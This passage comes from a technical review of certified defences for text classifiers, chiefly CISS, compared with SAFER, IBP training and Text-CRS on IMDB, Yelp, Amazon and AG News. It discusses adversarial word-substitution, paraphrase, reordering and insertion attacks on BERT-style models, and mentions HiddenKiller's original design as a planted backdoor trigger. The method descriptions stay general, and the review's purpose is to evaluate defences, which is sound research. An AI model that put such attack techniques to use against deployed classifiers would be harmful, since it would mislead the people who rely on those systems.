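where $V_e$ is the variance of the gender classifier's errors and $V_z$ the variance of gender itself. It then flips guesses until their correlation with the city matches $\hat r$. An observed correlation of 0.5 might become an estimate of 0.75 when the truth is 0.8.

With a gender classifier whose F1 was 0.784, this raised the location F1 by 10 to 15 points at the most extreme shifts, close to the result with recorded genders. But the method needs a reasonably good gender classifier. Discarding uncertain guesses instead raised the location F1 by only a few points. The table gives the standard deviation of the location F1 across shifts, so lower values mean steadier performance.

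| F1 of the gender classifier | Guesses used as they are | Guesses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| 0.670 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.124 |

In a harder task, identifying smokers from their tweets with gender as the confounder, the method lost about 5 points when there was no shift. Gender was "unobserved" only in the sense that the main training set had no gender labels. Landeiro and Culotta knew that it was the confounder and had other users to learn it from.

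### Tests with neural representations

All of these experiments used word lists and logistic regression, but larger networks have the same weakness. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested several kinds of misleading cue in text classification and found BERT vulnerable to all of them. Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were not reliably more robust, and methods designed to resist spurious correlations sometimes outperformed them.

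*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied Landeiro and Culotta's method to clinical notes from two sources: 2,528 from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive care patients in the MIMIC database. The label was whether a note recorded current or past drug abuse, which 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes did. The confounder was the source, since a classifier can learn to recognise a hospital's style of note and use it as a sign of drug abuse.

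In training, half of the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes were positive, so the ratio of the MIMIC share to the Washington share was 0.4. Ding and colleagues varied this ratio in testing from 0 to as much as 10, in 1,287 settings with five repetitions each. They represented the notes either as word lists or as vectors from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that places sentences of similar meaning close together. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, whose maximum is 1.

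| Change in the test data | Word lists | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC's share of positives far higher than in training | Adjustment gains 0.02–0.04 | Adjustment gains 0.04–0.06 |
| MIMIC's share of positives lower than in training | Adjustment loses 0.01–0.02 | Adjustment loses 0.01–0.02 |

The loss is expected. If positives become even rarer at MIMIC relative to Washington, the cue that the classifier learned becomes more useful, and adjustment discards that cue. The score depends only on how the classifier ranks the notes, so the averaging step cannot have affected it. The gains came entirely from including the source in training.

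Sentence-BERT gained more from adjustment partly because it had more room to improve. In the setting with equal numbers of notes from both sources, its scores after adjustment still ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for word lists. Ding and colleagues conclude that dense vectors seem less suited to the method. This is a concern for latent-space methods, although they kept the encoder fixed and CISS trains its own.

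Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained on interventional data directly. Their text task was to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a collection of forum posts that people had labelled for toxicity and for the identities mentioned. In the simulated observational data, a comment was toxic exactly when it had the label "female". In the interventional data, toxicity was independent of that label, so the intervention was on toxicity. They carried it out by selecting comments rather than rewriting them.

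The RepLIn method trains BERT features on observational and interventional data. Within the interventional data, it penalises any statistical dependence between the features for the two attributes. The baseline was trained on the same two kinds of data, with interventional examples sampled more often, but without the penalty. RepLIn lost less accuracy than the baseline when the link between identity and toxicity disappeared, though it became less effective at removing the dependence as interventional examples fell towards 1% of the training data.

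Sreekumar and Boddeti present their text results in a graph and give numerical results for other data. On artificial points in a plane, accuracy under intervention was 78.4% with RepLIn and 70.2% with the baseline when 1% of the training data was interventional, and 88.5% and 73.7% when half of it was. On photographs of faces, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the linked attribute, RepLIn's relative loss of accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than the baseline's. The method requires knowing which variable the intervention changed and what normally causes it.

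A causal detector of ChatGPT-written text deals with edits closer to those that CISS defends against. Mu, Lei and Li (2025), in *Trace Is in Sentences*, assume that the relations between sentences reveal the author, while word choice and topic mislead the detector. They intervene on word choice by replacing a random 30% of verbs and nouns with synonyms, and on topic by generating new content with the same relations between sentences. They add penalties in training that are meant to make the detector rely on those relations. One baseline is RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. The other is the same network trained further on synonym substitutions.

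| English test texts | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with substitutions | Causal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.88% | 99.59% | 99.60% |
| Synonyms substituted | 95.74% | 99.03% | 99.43% |
| Translated and translated back | 87.15% | 94.40% | 98.57% |
| Any alteration | 88.64% | 94.05% | 98.36% |

For substitutions, the type of edit used in training, ordinary training on altered texts closed most of the gap, and the causal detector added 0.4 points. On translated texts, it added 4.2 points. But the causal detector also had a different architecture and training data, and Mu and colleagues report no version that keeps these changes but drops the causal penalties. The penalty for word choice is also hard to interpret as published. It compares the label with the change in the prediction after the synonym swaps, although a detector that ignored word choice would show no change for any text. The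 results support training on altered texts more clearly than they support the causal design.

### From a shifted confounder to an attacker

Landeiro and Culotta's design isolates one cause of error. It can show how much adjustment helps when the confounder has been measured and its link to the label changes between training and test. But it changes only the mix of texts, so men in the test set still write as men did in the training set. An attacker rewrites one text at a time, picks the most damaging change, and can use features that nobody has labelled. For example, adjusting for gender shrinks the coefficient of "makeup", but there is no reason to expect it to change the coefficient of "discovered".

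Protection against shifted confounders might still carry over to attacks if both exploited the same features. Moayeri and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In their linear model, a predictor with weights $\theta$ faces an attacker who may add any change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ to the input. The worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\left(y - \theta\cdot(x+\delta)\right)^2 = \left(|y - \theta\cdot x| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

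The attacker's reach is therefore proportional to the $q$-norm of the weight vector, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the attacker's $p$-norm.

Suppose an object and its background always agree, and either is enough for prediction. If the attacker's budget limits straight-line distance ($p = 2$), then $q = 2$ as well. Putting a weight of 1 on the object alone gives a weight vector of length 1. Splitting that weight equally between object and background gives a length of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$, so using both reduces the attacker's reach by 29%.

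If the budget limits only the largest change to any one feature ($p = \infty$), the length is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. The background then helps only if it is harder to disturb. For example, if its values are three times as large, a weight of one third is enough, and using it alone cuts the reach to a third.

Word substitution with a fixed table resembles this second case, because changing one word does not prevent the attacker from changing another. Spreading the weight over more words therefore does not help unless some of them have no synonyms in the table.

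Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained against each type of attack. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes and measured the difference in accuracy. By this measure, nine of the ten networks trained with $p = 2$ relied on backgrounds more than the standard networks did, but only five of the ten trained with $p = \infty$ did. For one network trained with $p = 2$, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its standard counterpart. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* reports that with moderately biased data, training against $p = \infty$ attacks can instead reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

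Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious correlation to CIFAR-10 to show that one can help under attack. They tinted most images from five of the classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green, in both the training and test sets. Networks trained with this correlation had an advantage over networks trained without it, and the advantage was up to four times as large under attack as without an attack.

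Evidence from text is mixed. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared ordinary training with two remedies for spurious cues. *Debiasing* captures known biases separately so that the main network need not learn them. *Filtering* deletes the training examples that are easy for simple classifiers, in this case 90% of the training set.

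| Training | Accuracy on the original task | Average accuracy on data from elsewhere | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | Baseline |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | Better on every type of edit |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | Worse on every type of edit |

The edits included swapped characters and synonym substitutions. Filtering gave the best accuracy on new data and the worst under attack, so a method that handles a shift in the data may still fail against an attacker. Filtering also left the network with a tenth of the data, so the result does not isolate the effect of spurious cues. The debiasing result is the most favourable evidence here for the causal argument, but it came from biases that researchers had already identified, and debiasing lowered performance on the original task by nearly 8 points.

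Another remedy is to train on *counterfactually augmented data*, which pairs each text with a minimally edited version that has the opposite label. If changing only "gripping" to "tedious" flips a review's label, the rest of the review cannot determine that label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, found that a standard classifier's accuracy dropped by 10% to 37% on human-written edits of this kind. These edits test whether a classifier fails to change its answer when it should, which is the opposite of the failure an attack tests.

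*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) tested classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech on data from other sources and on adversarial examples. Training on the edited pairs improved results on data from other sources, but it "neither helps nor hinders performance on adversarial examples". The adversarial texts came from the original test data and may have kept some of its spurious cues, which would favour classifiers trained without the edited pairs.

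A more direct test would be to attack a back-door-adjusted classifier and count how many of the successful edits use words linked to the recorded confounder. Landeiro and Culotta's Twitter data would allow this, because the fitted coefficients already show which words are linked to it. Their horror-film samples could be used to test whether the noise in CISS gives any protection when the link between genre and sentiment changes.

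## Accuracy under the word substitutions the method was trained for

The main evidence for CISS is its performance under word substitution, the kind of edit it trains against. Zhao and colleagues used Yelp and IMDB to compare it with SAFER and IBP training, with Jia and colleagues' substitution table for all three methods. The attacker could replace any number of words. CISS and SAFER used BERT, while IBP training used a small convolutional network.

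Zhao and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with the ASCC algorithm. It represents each word as a blend of the vectors of its permitted replacements, searches for the most damaging blend over ten rounds, and then converts the result back into words.

| Method | Yelp, certified | Yelp, attacked | IMDB, certified | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | – | 50.09% | – | 5.68% |
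| IBP training | 83.81% | 84.45% | 68.60% | 74.80% |
| SAFER | 80.63% | 80.63% | 69.20% | 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 91.72% | 76.45% | 78.29% |

The two scores place CISS's true robustness on IMDB within a two-point range. The range for IBP training is wider, from 68.60% to 74.80%, so CISS leads by between 1.7 and 9.7 points. Its lead of nearly eight points in certified accuracy may be partly due to IBP's loose bounds. On Yelp, CISS leads IBP training by at least six points on both scores.

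SAFER's accuracy under attack is oddly identical to its certified accuracy, to the second decimal, on both datasets. This would mean that ASCC broke every text without a certificate, which it did not do against the other two methods. The table may instead repeat the certified numbers. If so, SAFER's accuracy under attack is probably higher than the table shows, and only the certified comparison with it is informative.

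### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A defence can usually gain robustness by giving up accuracy on unedited texts (clean accuracy). Zhao and colleagues trained each method at several strengths and plotted certified accuracy against clean accuracy. They varied the weight of the second loss, $\gamma$, for CISS, the amount of noise for SAFER, and the weight of the worst-case loss for IBP training. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the best possible curve is the diagonal where the two are equal.

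CISS's curve runs closest to that diagonal. SAFER's clean accuracy drops from 96% to 82% as the noise grows. Zhao and colleagues credit the CISS encoder, which adapts to the noise during training.

Being near the diagonal means that most of CISS's correct predictions come with a certificate, not that it makes many correct predictions. The paper shows its clean accuracy only in a graph. On IMDB, that accuracy must be at least the 78.29% CISS gets under attack, since an attack can only lower it. Plain BERT's clean accuracy is more than 92%, so CISS could be up to about 14 points less accurate.

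### Why SAFER did so much worse than before

Ye and colleagues had reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% for SAFER with BERT on IMDB, 18 percentage points higher than Zhao and colleagues got. The two evaluations differ mainly in the substitution table, and SAFER's proof shows why the table matters so much.

SAFER replaces each word $x$ with a random member of a set $P_x$ of up to $K$ related words. If the attacker swaps $x$ for a synonym $x'$, SAFER draws from $P_{x'}$ instead. The swap does no harm if the two sets are the same. Let $q_x$ be the smallest overlap between $P_x$ and the set of any permitted synonym, as a share of the set's size. When the attacker can change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

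$$q_X = 1 - \prod_x q_x.$$

SAFER can certify a prediction only if the winning label leads by more than $2q_X$. With two labels and a unanimous vote, the lead is 1, so the product of the overlaps must exceed one half. If a review has 100 replaceable words and each overlap is 99%, the product is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and SAFER can't certify the review however reliable the classifier is.

Ye and colleagues avoid this by building the sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain has at most $K$ words, every word in it gets the whole chain as its set, so the sets overlap completely. But the table of Jia and colleagues contains the enormous chain that connects "good" to "terrible". Small sets drawn from such a chain overlap only partly, and large sets make SAFER replace words with unrelated words. Zhao and colleagues blame these forced connections for SAFER's loss of clean accuracy.

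Ye and colleagues saw both problems even with their own synonym lists. Using a small convolutional network on IMDB, they certified 65.58% of reviews at $K=20$, 81.16% at $K=100$ and 65.13% at $K=1000$. Clean accuracy was about 88% at $K=20$ and $K=100$, but 67.54% at $K=1000$.

So CISS's large advantage over SAFER applies to a synonym table that suits SAFER poorly. This problem affects CISS less because its encoder can place two synonyms close together without merging them with every word they are linked to through a chain of synonyms.

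### A second measurement, by the authors of a rival method

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured SAFER and CISS again as baselines for its own smoothing method, which works on the sequence of word vectors and uses a different kind of randomness for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Random change | What the certified radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces words with synonyms, choosing closer ones more often | The sum of the replacements' ranks |
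| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | The sum of the distances that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffles all words and adds Gaussian noise to their vectors | Word movements, and the distance between new and displaced vectors |
| Deletion | Shuffles all words and blanks some out | Word movements, and the number of deleted words |

For substitution, Text-CRS ranks the synonyms of each word by similarity. SAFER picks every member of its set equally often, but Text-CRS lowers the probability by a constant factor $e^{-\epsilon}$ with each step down the list, so "good" becomes "excellent" more often than "admirable". If the top label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, the certified radius is

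$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln(1-p_A+p_B)\right\}.$$

This radius limits the sum of the ranks of the attacker's substitutions, where a word's closest synonym has rank 1, its second closest has rank 2, and so on. Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon = 5/s$, where the synonym list size $s$ is 50 for low noise, 100 for medium and 250 for high. With vote shares of 95% and 5%, the radius is 23 at low noise and 115 at high noise.

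The evaluation used 500 test texts from each of three collections: AG News (news articles in four topics, 43 words on average), Amazon product reviews (81 words) and IMDB (215 words). The table shows certified accuracy under substitution with BERT.

| Texts | Noise | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Low | 92.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| | Medium | 89.2% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| | High | 87.2% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
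| Amazon | Low | 90.2% | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| | Medium | 86.4% | 83.4% | 90.2% |
| | High | 86.2% | 83.2% | 87.6% |
| IMDB | Low | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| | Medium | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| | High | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

CISS scores lower than SAFER in eight of the nine rows. Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS is more accurate than CISS in all settings, but CISS scores more than five points higher than Text-CRS in the last row.

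Many of the gaps are small for a sample of 500. On IMDB at medium noise, SAFER beats CISS by two reviews. Only three differences between SAFER and CISS are clearly larger than chance would produce: SAFER's leads on AG News and Amazon at low noise, and CISS's lead on IMDB at high noise. CISS leads there because SAFER gets worse as the noise increases. CISS's accuracy hardly changes with the noise level, much as Zhao and colleagues found when they varied $\sigma$.

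### Why the two comparisons disagree

The three sets of measurements on IMDB with BERT look like this:

| Measured by | Substitution table | SAFER | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Their own | 87.35% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues' | 69.20% | 76.45% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neighbours by GloVe similarity, as in SAFER | 75.8–86.4% | 82.4–84.8% |

The substitution table probably accounts for much of SAFER's recovery. Zhang and colleagues say they built the synonym sets using the settings of Ye and colleagues, which are the conditions SAFER was designed for. In describing the experiments, they don't say which table CISS used.

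Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the rise in CISS's own figures. If its true certified accuracy were 76.45%, a random sample of 500 reviews would give 82.4% or more only about once in a thousand tries. Using 100,000 noisy copies instead of 30,000 should also make little difference, since Zhao and colleagues lost only about a point on IMDB when they cut the number to 300.

A likelier reason is that the two papers count different things as certified. Zhao and colleagues count a review only if its label survives every combination of permitted swaps. Zhang and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of texts that are correctly classified and certified, without stating a minimum radius for the certificate. At low noise, Text-CRS can certify only a small radius, with a budget of about 89 even if all 100,000 copies agree. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so an attacker could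 use up that budget by swapping fewer than half of them for their closest synonyms. The 89.6% for Text-CRS at low noise is therefore almost certainly not the share of reviews that are safe from unlimited substitution.

If CISS had to meet its usual, stricter condition in the same table, the comparison was unfair to it. If any positive radius in the latent space was enough, its figures are too high to compare fairly with the 76.45%. The paper also does not specify how "low", "medium" and "high", which refer to the length of synonym lists, were converted to a Gaussian $\sigma$ for CISS.

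Zhao and colleagues provide the better evidence on unlimited substitution, because they state that condition and use the same synonym table for every method. Their results don't establish that CISS beats SAFER in general. With synonym lists that suit SAFER, the two seem close on IMDB, and SAFER may be ahead on shorter texts.

The two comparisons also date from 2022 and 2023, and newer methods may well do better than CISS. Later certified defences often add randomness to the text itself. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models by randomly masking words and replacing them with similar ones, and *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at an adjustable rate.

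### What a certificate leaves out

CISS's certificate covers only word substitutions listed in one table. Text-CRS can also certify other edits, and its certified accuracy on IMDB with BERT at low noise is above 90% for reordering, insertion and deletion. But these certificates may cover very little. A deletion radius of 2 allows for two missing words. Moving the first word of a text to position 50 uses up 98 of a reordering radius of 100, because that word moves 49 places and 49 other words each move one.

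Zhang and colleagues also object that CISS's radius exists only in its latent space. A Text-CRS radius gives the number of close synonyms an attacker may use, and SAFER can certify against a chosen number of swaps. CISS gives only a yes or no for the whole table. If a review fails because $R$ is slightly smaller than $\hat{R}$, the user doesn't learn whether one swap could change the label or whether it would take fifty. Recomputing $\hat{R}$ for a smaller table of only the closest synonyms still wouldn't give a number of words.

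Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a related criticism of certified defences in general. They argue that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know whether other ordinary inputs lie within that distance. CISS does better here than most methods they discuss, because it compares its radius with the effect of a defined set of edits.

Their main warning is that a certificate issued in use shows only that the label won't change for texts close to the one the classifier received, not that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the text. Suppose an attacker adds an irrelevant sentence to a favourable review and CISS then calls it negative. CISS may also certify "negative", since it checks only word swaps around the altered review. Certified accuracy doesn't reflect this problem because researchers compute it on unaltered test texts whose correct labels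 they know.

The warning matters less for substitutions. If CISS certifies the text it received, and the original is one of that text's permitted versions, both get the same label, so the swaps can't have caused an error. This holds only if the substitution table is symmetric, meaning that if one word can replace another, the second can also replace the first. Ye and colleagues assume this, but lists of nearest neighbours need not be symmetric. For example, "film" can be among the eight words closest to "footage" even if "footage" is not among the eight closest to "film".

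Cullen and colleagues fear that words like "guarantee" will persuade organisations to drop other security measures. They also point out that an attacker who sees the certificates can avoid searching where no successful edit exists. They concede that partial protection is still useful. Their argument concerns how people present and use certificates, and their examples are mostly attacks of limited size on numerical inputs such as images. It gives operators a reason to doubt that a certified label is safe, but does not cast doubt on the 76.45% figure.

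### Whether the substitutions keep the meaning

A certificate is useful only if the permitted word substitutions preserve the correct label, and the causal argument also requires that they preserve the content.

Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) whether altered texts were semantically similar to their originals. The texts came from five attacks that substitute, reorder, insert or delete words, and all had fooled an undefended classifier. On average, ChatGPT answered yes for 73% of them. For TextFooler's substitutions, the figure was 58% on AG News, 78% on Amazon and 85% on IMDB.

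This is weak evidence that the attacks preserve meaning, although Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign of how serious the threat is. Two reviews of the same film can be similar overall and still reach opposite verdicts. The rate was also higher for the longer texts, which they attribute to small changes being harder to spot there. If so, ChatGPT sometimes answered yes because it missed the changes.

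Human judges are harsher when asked about meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. Those from a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, which is closer to "not sure" than to "disagree". Both averages are well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. In one passage, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

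The genetic attack is the more relevant of the two for CISS, because Jia and colleagues based their substitution table on it. Alzantot's attack can replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from the original, but Jia and colleagues allow only neighbours of the original word. Zhao and colleagues, however, dropped the language-model filter that both earlier versions used.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They required much greater similarity between each word and its replacement and between the original and altered sentences, and added a grammar checker. On IMDB, the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On Yelp, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. When they removed only the limit on word similarity, success on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. Most of TextFooler's success therefore came from replacements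 that aren't close synonyms.

Hauser and colleagues reach their higher estimate, that at least 96% of attacks are invalid, by multiplying probabilities. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps, shown with a few words of context, scored above "somewhat agree". If swaps are independent, a text with two swaps is valid in $0.24^2 \approx 6\%$ of cases and a text with three in about 1%. Averaging over the number of words TextFooler actually changes gives about 4% valid attacks. This standard is strict, because one doubtful word disqualifies a whole review, even if that word has no bearing on the verdict.

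They also found a simple defence. They trained BERT on texts with random synonym replacements. To classify a text, they then added up the outputs for eight randomly reworded copies. TextFooler's success rate on short Yelp reviews fell from 90% to 4%, and clean accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point. This is a form of smoothing, but they give no certificate and make no causal claim for it. They also describe the rewording as "reverting" attacks, which suggests that they ran TextFooler against the network without the rewording step. An attacker who knew about that step might do better.

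Results differ when researchers ask people to label the texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original and altered reviews from three sentiment datasets and asked whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the dataset's label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts.

The match varied widely across the nine attacks. It was 55.4%, barely better than guessing, for BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to find words that fit the gap. Words with opposite meanings, such as "gripping" and "tedious", can fit the same gap. The match was 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for Jia and colleagues' version of the genetic attack, neither significantly below the originals. But each attack had only about 210 judgements, too few to detect a small effect, and the 84.2% has a margin of error of roughly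 five points either way.

So people often think a swap has changed a review's meaning but still agree on whether the review is favourable. Jin and colleagues had found the same in a small check of TextFooler, where the label stayed the same for 92% of film reviews. Sentiment often survives word swaps because a review usually repeats its verdict in several places. Single words matter more when the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. On that task, *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy on TextFooler's texts fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

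Some attacks are valid. For example, the stricter TextFooler flips BERT's label for a one-line review by changing "film" to "films". *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people can write a substantial number of meaning-preserving substitutions that fool a classifier. Defending against substitution is therefore worthwhile, but plain BERT's drop to 5.68% accuracy overstates the danger from edits that a careful reader would accept.

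The label study is the more encouraging one for CISS, because it suggests that swaps like those in CISS's table don't change how people label most reviews, as a useful certificate requires. But the judges saw texts from attacks that stop as soon as the classifier changes its label. CISS has to keep its label even when the attacker replaces every word that has a listed synonym, with no filter for whether the synonyms fit the context. None of these studies showed people texts altered to that extent, and for some of the reviews counted in the 76.45%, the permitted swaps may produce versions that readers would label differently.

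The ratings of meaning are a bigger problem for the causal argument. If a swap turns "riveting" into "baffling", the content changes even if the review is still favourable overall, so $p(y|do(x))$ should drop. A classifier trained to ignore that swap is more stable than the interventional distribution it is supposed to estimate.

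## Tests with attacks the method was not trained for

CISS trains its encoder on word swaps from a single table. If its noise removes confounding in general, the protection should extend to other kinds of edits, since a reviewer's style includes sentence structure as well as vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues anticipated this. They suggest that strict professional critics may favour particular sentence structures, and note that training may not be able to cover every such habit.

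### The test in the CISS paper

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two attacks it was not trained for, each combined with word substitution. HiddenKiller paraphrases a sentence by changing its grammatical structure, and they strengthened it by adding irrelevant sentences. The editing attack repeats some words and deletes others at random, with an edit distance of 10 on Yelp and 50 on IMDB.

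| Texts and attack | IBP training | SAFER | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, paraphrase | 73.7% | 67.1% | 80.7% |
| Yelp, editing | 75.3% | 69.0% | 83.1% |
| IMDB, paraphrase | 67.7% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| IMDB, editing | 67.1% | 66.2% | 74.3% |

CISS has the highest score in every row. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smoothing in the latent space, which they think removes the effects of some confounders that training did not cover.

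CISS already led IBP training in certified accuracy under substitution alone, by 6.8 points on Yelp and 7.9 on IMDB. With the held-out edits, its lead is between 6.7 and 7.8 points. CISS lost 9.9 points on Yelp when the paraphrases were added, and IBP training lost 10.1, although IBP training uses no noise and involves no confounder. So CISS kept its lead but showed little sign of special resistance to unfamiliar edits. The comparison is more favorable to CISS if the baseline is accuracy under the ASCC attack, because its lead on IMDB there was only 3.5 points.

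The right baseline depends on what the numbers measure, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The table's caption describes them as certified accuracy against word substitution, but the text introduces the experiment as an empirical test. No certificate covers the paraphrases, insertions or deletions, because $\hat{R}$ limits only the effect of word swaps. Zhao and colleagues may have altered each review and then certified the altered version against further swaps, but such a certificate would not show whether the paraphrase itself had changed the label. The headline figure, for Yelp under the paraphrase attack, also differs between versions of the paper. It is 79.4% in one abstract and 80.7% in the table.

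The attacks were only partly new to CISS, which had been trained with substitution. The new parts also seem fairly weak. HiddenKiller was designed to plant a sentence structure in the training data as a secret trigger, and Zhao and colleagues describe no search for the most damaging paraphrase. The editing attack picks its deletions at random. The table has no scores for either attack without substitution, or for plain BERT, so readers can't tell how much harm the unfamiliar edits do by themselves.

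### Five attacks in a rival's test

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test when they evaluated Text-CRS. TextFooler supplied the substitutions. The other four attacks make edits that neither SAFER nor CISS can certify:

- WordReorder shuffles several consecutive words.
- SynonymInsert adds synonyms of words already in the text.
- BAE-Insert adds words that a language model predicts for the gap.
- InputReduction repeatedly deletes the least important word.

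Each attack ran on undefended classifiers until it had produced 1,000 texts that fooled one, and each defence then classified 500 of these. The table shows the results with BERT. The TextFooler row gives certified accuracy, so it is not comparable with the other rows, which give attacked accuracy.

| Attack | AG News, SAFER | AG News, CISS | Amazon, SAFER | Amazon, CISS | IMDB, SAFER | IMDB, CISS |
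|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (certified) | 93.2% | 71.4% | 87.0% | 75.4% | 83.8% | 25.6% |
| WordReorder | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.0% | 88.0% | 80.2% | 24.8% |
| SynonymInsert | 77.8% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| BAE-Insert | 79.8% | 74.0% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 77.0% | 33.0% |
| InputReduction | 55.8% | 59.0% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.6% | 29.8% |

Text-CRS had a certified accuracy of between 68.4% and 93.6% on the same texts. Zhang and colleagues report that its average certified accuracy across the five attacks is 64 percentage points higher than SAFER's. That gap comes largely from scoring SAFER at 0% on the four attacks it cannot certify.

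On Amazon reviews, CISS matches or beats SAFER on every attack except TextFooler. Its lead of 30 reviews out of 500 on reordering is larger than chance would easily produce, but its lead of 16 articles on AG News deletions could be due to chance. The two methods have identical scores for both insertion attacks on Amazon, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The design affects the scores in two opposite ways. First, the sample contains no easy cases, because every text in it had already fooled plain BERT. SynonymInsert, for example, fooled BERT on only a quarter of the AG News articles it tried, so CISS's score of 74.6% is for the most fragile quarter. CISS would probably score higher on ordinary articles under the same attack.

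However, nobody searched for edits that fool CISS. WordReorder cut BERT's accuracy to 5.3% on Amazon and 7.5% on IMDB, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reordering lowered BERT's accuracy by an average of 15.4%. The much larger drop here suggests that they tried many shuffles of each text and kept one that fooled BERT. That shuffle may not fool another network, so the 88.0% is weak evidence that CISS would withstand an attacker who could query it.

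Some of the edits also changed the meaning of the text. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the altered IMDB reviews with the originals, it rated as similar 60% of the reordered reviews, 73% of those with deletions, 71% of those with BAE-Insert insertions and 85% of those with SynonymInsert insertions. The test counts the original label as correct even when the altered review no longer supports it. This affects all the methods, so it casts more doubt on their absolute scores than on their ranking.

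### The collapse on IMDB

CISS's scores on IMDB differ greatly from everything else known about it. The same evaluation measured its certified accuracy at 82.4% to 84.8% on unaltered IMDB reviews. Zhao and colleagues measured 74.3% under an editing attack that also inserts and deletes words. SAFER stayed above 70% under the same kinds of edits.

The scores are below chance. IMDB has two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time, but CISS was right on a quarter to a third of the reviews. Unless it abstained very often, it gave most of these reviews the same wrong label that the attack had induced in plain BERT. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. They were testing a competitor's method, so they had less reason to investigate a bad result than its inventors would have had. However, their figures for CISS on the other two datasets look unremarkable.

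The strictness of certification does not explain CISS's low scores, because four of the five scores require no certificate. Shifted word positions can't fully explain them either, since TextFooler replaces words in place and CISS scores just as low against it.

CISS misclassified three quarters of the sample, and the errors it makes on unaltered reviews can explain only a minority of these failures. At its best noise level, CISS was right on at least 84.8% of unaltered reviews. WordReorder fooled BERT on 92% of its attempts, so the reviews on which it succeeded are nearly a cross-section of the dataset. Even if all the reviews that CISS gets wrong without an edit were among them, they would make up less than a fifth of the sample.

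Three candidates remain, all of them guesses:

- **Real fragility on long texts.** IMDB reviews are by far the longest of the three kinds of text. Edits that change a fixed share of the words make more changes in a long review, and these can add up to a larger move in the latent space. Zhao and colleagues' own editing test counts against this, because CISS did well on IMDB at an edit distance of 50.
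- **A mismatch in the input.** The attack software may have saved the altered reviews with different punctuation, word splitting or length limits from those that CISS saw in training. This would explain why five very different attacks gave such similar scores.
- **Swapped labels.** If the two labels were reversed in the IMDB run, CISS's attacked accuracy would really be about 67% to 75%, close to SAFER's. On AG News, with four labels, a reversal would look different, and on Amazon it evidently didn't happen.

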